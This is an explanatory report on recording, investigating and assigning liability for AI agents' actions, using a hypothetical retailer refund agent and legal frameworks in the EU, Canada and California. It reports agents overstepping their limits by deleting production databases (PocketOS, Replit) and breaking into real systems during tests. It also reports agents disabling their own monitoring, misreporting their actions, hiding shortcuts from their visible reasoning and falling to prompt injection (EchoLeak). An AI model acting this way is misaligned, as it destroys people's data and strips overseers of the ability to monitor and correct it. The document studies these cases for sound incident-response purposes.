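None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to two later dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

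- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, where the Act classes it as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

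The refund desk is probably not high-risk, since deciding whether to refund a lamp is not among these uses. Its owner may still want to keep records longer than the six-month minimum. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office supervises many AI systems whose supplier also develops the underlying model. The Office can order such a supplier to retain any data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance, and can fine it up to five years after an infringement. A supplier that deletes everything after six months may have no records to defend itself with, and one that deletes automatically needs a way to pause deletion when an order arrives.

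### What detailed records cost

Storage is a minor cost for the refund desk. If each claim's audit record takes up 10 kilobytes, 2,000 claims a day need about 7 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If every customer also sends a 3-megabyte photograph, the photographs need about 2.2 terabytes a year.

Long runs cost more because the software resends the whole conversation each time it calls the model. A trace that saves the full input of every call therefore stores the early messages many times. If each of 50 calls adds the same amount of text, the trace holds 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 portions instead of 50, about 25 times as much. Storing each message once and referring to it in later entries avoids this duplication without losing evidence.

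More seriously, the log becomes a second copy of the retailer's most sensitive data. Customers mention illnesses, addresses and family disputes when they explain why they want refunds. A trace may also capture credentials from the software's requests to other systems, and anyone who reads the log could use those credentials until they expire. The retailer should prevent the software from ever logging a credential's secret value, because auditors only need to know which credential the agent used. Complete records also conflict with the principle in European data protection law that companies should collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not establish which remedies would leave enough evidence for an audit.

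| Choice | What it protects | What the retailer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Names, card numbers and secrets stay out of the log | Details that later prove important, such as the exact wording of a prompt injection |
| Separate stores for events and content | Engineers can fix faults without reading customers' messages | A single complete record; if a reference breaks, nobody can interpret the entry |
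| Deletion after a fixed period | Old data cannot leak | The evidence for any dispute that starts later |

Redaction is the riskiest of these for an audit because nobody can reverse it. If the software replaces every card number with the word "card", the auditor can't check whether the refund went to the card that paid for the order. The retailer can avoid that by replacing each card number with its own code, and using the same code every time. Redaction software will also miss some personal data, especially in photographs.

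Keeping the records in separate stores, with different retention periods, loses the least information. The retailer could, for example, keep messages and photographs for one year, and a short record of amounts, codes, rule versions and approvals for five. After the first year, an auditor could still check whether the $120 refund had prior approval, but not whether the lamp was broken. The short record remains personal data as long as the retailer can match a code to a customer, so it needs a deletion date too.

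Separate stores also resolve a conflict between deletion and hash chains. If a customer's message is part of a chained record, deleting it breaks the chain, and an auditor cannot distinguish a lawful deletion from tampering. If the record contains only the message's fingerprint, the retailer can delete the message and leave the chain intact. When the deleted data is short and predictable, such as a card number, a computer can recover it by trying every possible value until one matches the fingerprint. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the data before calculating the fingerprint, then deleting that value along with the data.

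Finally, the log records employees as well as the agent. From the approvals alone, a manager could work out how fast clerk 17 decides, how often they refuse, and when they take breaks. Clerks who expect to be ranked on speed will approve faster, and those who expect to be ranked on refusals will turn away honest customers, so the approvals become less reliable as evidence.

The retailer can identify clerks by code, as in the sample record, and let only one person, who works outside the refund desk, match codes to names for a stated reason. This makes some misconduct harder to spot. If a clerk regularly approves bad claims from a friend, a supervisor will see the pattern under a code but has to ask whose it is. The retailer should also be careful about using AI to score clerks from the log. Annex III covers employment, so the scoring system could be high-risk and have its own logging duties,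 even though the refund agent is not high-risk.

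## Reconstructing what an agent did after an incident

On Saturday, a retailer's agent refunds $95 to a shopper who reported a broken $45 kettle. The refund is below the $100 limit, so no clerk sees it, and the trace shows three successful tool calls. On Monday, the shopper writes to the retailer about the $95. The retailer now has to find out why the agent paid that amount, whether it overpaid anyone else, and whether it is still doing so.

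### The inquiry, step by step

The same eight steps apply whether an agent has overpaid a shopper or deleted a database.

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credentials.
2. Preserve the evidence before anyone repairs anything. Suspend automatic deletion, copy the logs, instructions and settings, and note the exact model version.
3. Build a timeline from the records of the systems the agent acted on, here the order system, the payment system and the bank.
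4. Compare the timeline with the agent's trace and look for events that appear in only one of them.
5. Find the first wrong step and the conditions that let it do harm.
6. Repair the damage, then the conditions.
7. Notify the people affected and anyone else who has to act.
8. Add the case to the tests the agent must pass before it returns to work.

Whoever stops the agent should avoid destroying evidence. Deleting the machine it runs on also deletes any logs stored there, while revoking its credentials leaves the logs intact. Notification comes late in the list because the retailer first has to know whom to notify, but it shouldn't wait for a full explanation.

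The timeline starts with the other systems' records because the trace contains only what passed through the software around the model. For the kettle, the two sets of records look like this.

| Time | Order and payment systems | Agent's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | The supplier of the order software installs an update | No entry |
| Saturday 09:14:02 | The look-up returns "amount: 95.00" | The look-up returns "amount: 95.00" |
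| 09:14:20 | No entry | The model requests a $95 refund |
| 09:14:22 | $95 goes to the original card | The payment succeeded |

The update changed the meaning of "amount" from the price of the item to the total for the whole order, which included a $50 toaster. An engineer who read only the trace would find nothing wrong with it.

The first wrong step is the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the harm, in this case the look-up at 09:14:02. The error caused harm because the payment system compared refunds with the order total instead of the item's price. The retailer can then search the payment records from Friday evening onwards for refunds larger than the item's price. If it finds 90 customers who were overpaid by an average of $60, the agent's mistake, which one customer reported, cost $5,400.

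### What an inquiry needs, and who holds it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other safety-critical industries use to investigate accidents. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors, such as the model's training, its standing instructions and the surrounding code, stay the same from run to run. Contextual factors, such as the task, tools and information, are specific to a particular run. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose an action or carried it out. The term doesn't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

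Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but the other factors make them possible. An inquiry that stops at "the model made a mistake" therefore misses most of the available fixes. For example, if a prompt injection makes an agent send out private data, the supplier can improve the filter and the deployer can block the website that carried the injection.

To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, and information about the system's tools. No single organisation is likely to have all three.

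| Information | What it can help to settle | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model received and produced, including written reasoning | Whether an injection or a misread instruction came before the error | The deployer and the model's developer, though the developer may keep the full reasoning to itself |
| Logs of the surrounding software | Whether a filter missed something or an error message got lost | The deployer or the agent's supplier |
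| Versions, settings and change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the fault | The developer and the supplier |
| The tools' versions, errors, and state before and after the run | What the agent could do and what it changed | The deployer and whoever operates the tool |
| Accounts and permissions that a user supplied | How the agent got its access | The user |

Investigators need change logs to recognize when several updates may have combined to cause a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company concluded that several training changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together.

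Outsiders often can't establish why an agent acted as it did, even when they know what happened. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public record whether the model mistook the instructions for a legitimate request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Determining this would require the model's inputs, outputs and reasoning. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain any of these because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

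The evidence may also be deleted before anyone investigates. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer from the start if an agent handles purchases or financial decisions.

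### The PocketOS deletion

An investigator's understanding of the deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 depends heavily on whose account they read. Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the deletion. Abdelwahab replied for the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Press reports are less reliable on the details. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both sides but at one point describes the coding tool Cursor as Railway's, though the two companies are separate.

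| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hits a credential mismatch in the test environment. It finds a Railway token in an unrelated file and deletes the volume, or storage unit, that holds the live database. This takes nine seconds. | Crane; Abdelwahab confirms the token and the deletion |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive and Abdelwahab on X | Crane |
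| Saturday 25 April | PocketOS runs on a three-month-old backup while drivers arrive to collect cars that the rental firms have no record of | Crane |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data, within 30 minutes of its chief executive getting involved | Leib, quoting both men |

Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token could delete anything in the account, but they disagree about why. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains. He writes that Railway didn't warn him the token could do more, and that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that its process didn't make the choice obvious.

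The accounts contradict each other about whether a token could be limited to one environment, but not necessarily about whether it could be limited to certain operations. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and he mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. A token limited to the live project might therefore still have been able to delete that project's database, even if Crane wanted it only for domains. Railway's record of the token and a test of the options available that month could settle whether it was.

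The backups looked lost because the command also removed them from view. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But Railway kept disaster backups at another site, and these survived. Until Sunday, Crane's customers rebuilt their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. An investigator builds a timeline in much the same way, from records the failure did not touch.

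Each group of causes in Ezell and colleagues' framework applies here. The rules against destructive commands were text in the agent's instructions, which the model could ignore. The agent could access a powerful token, and Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion. The agent also acted as though the volume belonged only to the test environment. If it had stopped to ask about the credential mismatch, the other failures would not have led to the deletion that day.

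Crane and Abdelwahab both have an interest in where the blame falls. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says little about his own company leaving a token in a file that an agent could read. Abdelwahab emphasises the agent's behaviour, but Railway also changed its own system, announcing on 1 May that deletions through its API now wait 48 hours too (Railway, 2026).

A similar incident happened earlier at Replit, a platform for building software with AI. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions to change nothing during a freeze. Written instructions failed to prevent the deletion in both cases, and both users at first believed that recent data was gone, Crane because of Railway's interface and documentation, and Lemkin because the agent wrongly told him that restoring the database was impossible. Replit responded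 by separating development databases from live ones.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

PocketOS discovered its loss within minutes because its customers could not work, but an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for months if it looks plausible. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

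Anthropic had instructed its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions," according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The form worked as intended, so an alert for failed tool calls would not have fired.

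Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the false tip. The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." If Anthropic had kept records of the run for only 30 days, nobody could have reconstructed it by then.

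An OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare data in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable." A delay like this can include time when the agent's operator hadn't noticed the problem and time when it knew but hadn't told the victim. An inquiry should establish when each period began and ended, because better monitoring shortens only the time before the operator notices.

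Organisations often can't be relied on to notice that an agent has broken into their systems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had detected the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic's search for further cases shows that an organisation can easily miss incidents in its own records. It found the first three intrusions by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group, it discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth intrusion from seven months earlier. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs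 of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the four known cases and no others as serious.

The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of all intrusions would still have a 6% chance of finding all four, and these cases were easier to find if Anthropic designed the search with them in mind. A retailer can run a stronger check by planting 50 altered traces among its real ones and counting how many the search finds.

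A search also misses events outside its criteria. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some cases involved American government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency. These cases are consistent with September's result, because that search covered only intrusions at least as serious as the first four.

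### Why the agent's own account is a lead and not proof

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying." Crane presents this as a confession, but a model questioned after a run generates its answer from the text in its context, including the question. It doesn't look up a stored record of why it chose the command, so its explanation can be wrong even if it reads smoothly.

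An investigator can still use such an answer by checking each claim against a record. Railway's logs can confirm the deletion. The agent wrote that it hadn't opened Railway's documentation, and the trace can show whether that is true. No record can confirm that it "guessed", so that part of the confession remains a hypothesis.

Agents also give false accounts of what they did. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). In Lemkin's case, a user who believed the agent's statement about recovery might never have tried to restore the database.

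In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it regretted making that claim "based solely on what Claude said it believed." Its researchers had taken the tool results from one attack by Claude Mythos 5 and shown them one at a time to other copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the attack the model had clearly noted such signs in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

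The model's answers also depended on how the question was framed. When researchers paused the run and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. An investigator who asked only once would have missed this inconsistency. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

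Reasoning that a model writes during a run has an advantage over a later explanation because questions about the incident haven't influenced it, but it can still leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the model's improvement.

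The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Visible reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

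The reasoning is still useful. Anthropic trusts it and the answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. At the refund desk, reasoning that mentions "the $95 kettle" would lead an engineer to the order look-up within minutes. The order system's records would then show whether the look-up was the cause.

### Replaying the run

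Engineers usually investigate a software fault by reproducing it, but an agent may behave correctly on a rerun even though nobody has fixed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's tests. At that rate, there is a 49% chance that three reruns will show no problem, and an investigator needs 13 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

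A rerun can also show an agent behaving worse than it did in the original incident. One of Anthropic's research models broke into a company's system and stopped when it realised the system was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript of the incident, the model continued the attack in most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Random variation isn't the only obstacle. By Monday, the retailer's order software may have another update, the kettle claim is closed, and the supplier may have replaced the model. To recreate Saturday's conditions, the retailer needs to have saved:

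- the exact text the model received at every call, including instructions, tool descriptions and tool results
- the model version and its settings, such as how much randomness it uses
- the version of the surrounding software
- the state of the tools before and after the run, including the order and any earlier refunds
- the date and time that the agent had access to

The exact text matters most in long runs, where software may replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary to save space. In the Mythos 5 attack, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm was near zero before one such summary and about 40% just after it. An investigator who has the original messages but not the summary can't recreate the model's input after the summary.

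Small differences in where a reminder appears also change the outcome. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only certain systems were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it received, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

With this material, an engineer can play the run back without calling the model, which shows what happened. They can also restart the model from a chosen point and change one thing, which helps show why it happened. In the kettle case, the engineer could run the model 100 times with the look-up returning $95 and 100 times with it returning $45. If the model refunds $95 in nearly every run of the first group and $45 in nearly every run of the second, the look-up caused the overpayment. These runs need a simulated payment tool, as shadow mode does.

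The same technique can show whether an agent lacked information or had it and did not act on it. When Anthropic added hints that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but continued at much the same rate. It stopped using its original route only when told unmistakably that the system was live, and in 22% of those runs it still looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan. These experiments are limited because another model has to invent the tool results that follow each change, and the earlier misbehaviour in the transcript may encourage more of the same.

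If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the retailer can still play the run back but can't experiment on it. A newer model that handles the claim correctly doesn't show why the old one failed.

### Software that looks for the responsible step

The kettle refund took three tool calls, so a person can read the whole trace. But Anthropic's cybersecurity runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems.

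One method is to give the model the complete log and ask which agent and step were responsible. Another is to reveal the log one step at a time and ask whether a mistake has just occurred. The third is to ask which half of the log contains the mistake, then keep halving that part until one step remains. Halving takes only six questions for a 64-step log, but one wrong answer discards the part that contains the mistake. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, all six will be right only 53% of the time.

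The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%. Those figures come from models that are now well over a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do. They still show that identifying the agent responsible is easier than identifying the step where it failed, and a deployer with only one agent needs to know the step. A retailer shouldn't accept an automatic method's findings until it has tested the method on past incidents whose cause it already knows.

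Stronger models haven't removed the need for checking. In its 2026 inquiry, Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify other models' writing, and its staff could not verify every result. Anthropic trusts comparisons, such as how often a model attacks with and without a warning, more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict in both groups. It also searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reading of evidence and found no single root cause.

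An automatic method is more useful for suggesting steps that may have caused the failure. The retailer could request the five most suspicious steps, correct each one in turn, and rerun the agent from that point. If correcting a step usually prevents the failure, that step is a likely cause, regardless of the software's explanation for flagging it.

### Turning the cause into a test

A repair should address the conditions that allowed the incident as well as the step that went wrong. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the October cases. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had already deployed software that blocks an action when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. Engineers can run such controls on the saved transcripts to see whether they would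 have worked. For instance, the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main intrusions.

Anthropic also added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests that could not be solved within the permitted systems. In its simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30% rate may therefore not carry over to live systems, but it is still too high to treat the problem as fixed.

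To test its repair, the retailer can give the agent a look-up that returns the order total as the item's price and see whether the agent notices. It can then send a $95 request for the $45 kettle straight to the payment system, which should refuse it whatever the agent does. It should also test similar errors, such as a price in another currency or the price of two kettles instead of one, because the next update is unlikely to break the same field in the same way.

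## Deciding who answers for an agent's actions

By Monday evening, the retailer knows that its agent refunded $95 for a $45 kettle because an update changed the meaning of one field in the order software. Someone must still write to the 90 overpaid customers, repair the payment check, and bear the $5,400 loss. If nobody has assigned these responsibilities in advance, staff have to assign them during the incident, when each of them has a reason to blame someone else.

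### What to settle before release

| Decision | A workable answer at the refund desk | What can happen without one |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the agent | The head of refunds, by name, with a deputy | A complaint circulates between engineering, finance and customer service |
| Who may change its instructions and access | An engineer proposes the change; the owner and the security lead must both agree | An engineer adds a tool, and nobody repeats the risk rating |
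| Who approves exceptions | A supervisor, for claims that the rules don't allow | Clerks reword claims until the agent accepts them |
| Who can stop it | The named person on each shift, without asking anyone | Staff look for a manager while the agent keeps paying |
| Who compensates a person it harms | A customer-service manager with a budget for it | Everyone agrees that the customer is right, and nobody pays |

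An agent's owner should be one person with the authority to delay a release, pay for a repair or remove a tool. An owner without that authority can only pass problems on to someone who has it.

Companies don't agree on who should answer for an agent's actions. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports that 98% of executives had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. When asked who was responsible for harm by agents, however, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. The other 83% may have named other roles, so their agents may still have owners. But making the board responsible for AI risk in general doesn't settle whom a clerk should call about a wrong refund.

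IBM, which sells AI and consulting, surveyed 3,221 executives at large employers in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that the survey records executives' own accounts and that nobody audited the failures they reported.

### Who answers in each setting

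A clerk who pays a refund with a copilot's help has made the decision and should be able to explain it. The copilot's owner answers for the quality of its drafts and for giving the clerk enough time to check them.

When a clerk delegates a claim to an agent, the clerk can still interrupt the run. The clerk therefore answers for choosing a suitable claim and for reacting to what the screen shows, while the owner answers for the agent's tools and limits. The ability to interrupt is of little use if the action is fast. In the kettle case, the money moved two seconds after the model requested the refund, so a clerk watching the screen would hardly have had time to stop it.

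In an autonomous workflow, the process owner answers for every payment that the settings allow. An engineer who wrote a faulty instruction should explain it, but the owner is still responsible for having accepted it.

Responsibility for an agent's actions can shift without anyone noticing. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose four stages, from assisted agents, where people make the decisions, to governed autonomy, where agents act within policy limits. An agent would advance only after it had proved reliable. They illustrate the idea with an email agent but haven't tested it in production. At the refund desk, a small change in settings has the same effect as moving to a new stage. When the retailer raised the limit for payment without approval from $50 to $100, responsibility for refunds between those amounts passed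 from the clerks to the owner, who should agree to that in writing.

None of this concerns the customer, who bought from the retailer and can expect an answer from it in all three settings.

### One wrong refund along the supply chain

Several companies helped to produce the $95 refund, and none of them saw the whole process.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
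| Shopper, as user | The wording of the claim | The kettle's price, but nothing about the look-up |
| Retailer, as deployer | The refund rules, the agent's tools and the payment check | That the check compared refunds with the order total, and that an update was due, if the supplier announced it |
| Agent supplier | The software around the model, including any warning about unusual tool results | That updates can change a tool's results, but not what this retailer's fields mean |
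| Model developer | How readily the model questions a doubtful number | That its models sometimes accept one, but nothing about this retailer |
| Order-software supplier, as tool provider | The meaning of "amount" and the notice it gave | That the meaning had changed, but perhaps not that an agent used the field to pay refunds |

The order-software supplier introduced the error, and the retailer could most easily have blocked it, by capping each refund at the item's price. The agent supplier and the model developer contributed less because their software acted on a number that looked valid.

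The answer would be different if the order software had returned $45, but the agent supplier had switched to a new model overnight and that model refunded $95. The supplier would have known about the change when the retailer didn't. Few companies would be well placed to notice it, since only 21% of the executives in IBM's survey said their organisation continuously monitored risks from third-party AI.

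The kettle's buyer gained $50, but an update could just as easily cost a customer money. If a shopper returns a $180 coat and the agent refunds only $130, someone still owes the shopper $50. The shopper shouldn't have to work out which of four companies caused the shortfall.

### How logs can stand in for accountability

Suppose the agent refuses a $180 claim and the shopper complains. The retailer replies, perhaps correctly, that its log shows the agent read the policy and followed every step, but the shopper wanted someone to look at the photograph again. Shi and DiFranzo argue that good logs can create an appearance of accountability when nobody has the duty or the power to change the outcome. Customers then have to prove the mistake themselves, without access to the log and usually after the best moment to intervene has passed.

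Their remedy is to follow a single action through seven stages and look for the point where the connection breaks. For the refused claim, the retailer would ask:

1. **Permission:** who allowed the agent to refuse claims, and under which rules?
2. **Action:** which step affected the shopper?
3. **Trace:** what connects the shopper's message, the rule and the refusal?
4. **Checkpoint:** could anyone have stopped the refusal before the agent sent it?
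5. **Validation:** did anyone check it against evidence other than the agent's own summary?
6. **Recovery:** who can pay the $180 now, and how soon?
7. **Contestation:** how does the shopper get someone to review the decision?

Most of the 63 public documents in their study clearly described tools and traces, but only 2 clearly described recovery and only 1 described a way to challenge an action. The latter was a general framework for designing AI that people can contest, and did not describe a working agent. Another 38 documents mentioned recovery and 28 mentioned challenges, but without enough detail to follow, for example by mentioning feedback but not who reviews it. Thirty clearly acknowledged effects on people other than the user, but they rarely offered those people any procedure.

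The sample misses any controls that companies keep private, and most of it (46 of the 63) is research papers, which have little reason to describe customer service. The other 17 show the same pattern. Of these, 11 clearly describe tool control, 9 traces, 1 a way to challenge an action, and none recovery. A company might still explain refunds and appeals in its terms of service, which the sample may not have included. The seven stages are useful as a checklist, but nobody has yet tested whether companies that complete them treat customers better.

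Each refusal at the refund desk should give the claim number, the rule the agent applied, and a way to reach a person who can issue a refund. That person should see the shopper's message and photograph as well as the agent's summary. The complaint route should also work for people without an account, such as a cardholder whose money went to someone else. The gym customer who lost a waiting-list place to another person's AI assistant had no such route.

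Reviewing disputed refusals takes a modest amount of staff time. If the agent refuses 400 claims a day and one shopper in 20 asks for a review, a clerk who spends ten minutes on each review needs about three hours and 20 minutes a day. To test the review process, the retailer could give ten outsiders a wrongly refused claim each and record how many get the money and how quickly.

### The law in Canada, California and the European Union

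In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that passengers travelling after a death in the family could claim a reduced fare once the trip was over. The airline's policy did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the claim "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

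The Air Canada chatbot decision is a limited guide to liability for agents. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today notes, isn't a court decision. It also concerned a chatbot that only gave information, not an agent that takes actions. The tribunal based liability on negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company with thorough test results could argue that it had taken such care. Air Canada provided little evidence and didn't supply the contract terms it relied on.

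The case also shows why somebody needs the authority to pay. An Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the order to pay came a year later.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

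The statute doesn't make a company automatically liable, because the plaintiff still needs a valid claim and the defendant may present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The retailer couldn't tell a California court that its agent acted alone, but it could blame the update to the order software. Courts may have to decide when arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm amounts to arguing that the AI acted alone.

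The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product, including software supplied through the cloud. A company that develops an agent, even for its own use, is a manufacturer. So is a company that presents itself as the maker of somebody else's agent by putting its name on it. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December of that year, according to the French trade outlet ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

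The directive leaves out most of what could go wrong at a refund desk.

| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Injures someone or damages private property | Yes |
| Deletes a customer's family photographs | Yes, for losses such as the cost of restoring them |
| Refunds $130 instead of $180 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | No, because only people can claim, and not for data they use professionally |
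| Discriminates or reveals private information | Not on that ground alone, though other laws may apply |

The opening recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) exclude purely financial loss but leave claims under other laws intact, so the shopper with the coat would rely on ordinary contract law. Users who give an agent access to their money may have less protection. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who share their login details with an agent will bear any resulting losses.

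For harms that the directive does cover, its rules on evidence matter as much as its definition of a product. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, and can require the company to present it in an understandable form. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

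The duty extends only to evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that keeps no logs has none to disclose. But a court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, and a company without logs would struggle to rebut that presumption.

Several companies can be liable for the same damage. If the agent supplier and the model developer are both liable for €1,000 of lost photographs, the customer can collect the full amount from either, and whichever pays can seek a share from the other. The model developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in the design of the supplier's product. Neither company can use a contract to exclude its liability to the customer, or pay less because an outsider contributed to the damage, for example by writing a prompt injection that exploited a defect.

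### Should the deployer answer for everything?

One view is that the deployer should answer for everything its agent does. The retailer chose the agent, set its limits, saves money by using it, and is the only company in the chain that the customer knows. A retailer that always pays also has a good reason to add safeguards, such as the cap at the item's price.

But the retailer can't repair other companies' software. Suppose the faulty update costs 500 retailers $5,400 each, or $2.7 million in all. The order-software supplier could have prevented it with $50,000 of testing, while separate checks at $2,000 per retailer would cost $1 million. If only retailers pay for the losses, the supplier has little reason to do that testing. Those who would hold the retailer responsible can reply that it may pay its customers and then recover the money from the supplier, or switch suppliers. That works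 better for a large retailer than for a small one that has to accept the supplier's standard contract.

Others hold that each party in the supply chain should be responsible for what it controls. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI developers to the maker of a phone charger that explodes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Holding developers and suppliers responsible gives them a reason to fix faults that only they can fix.

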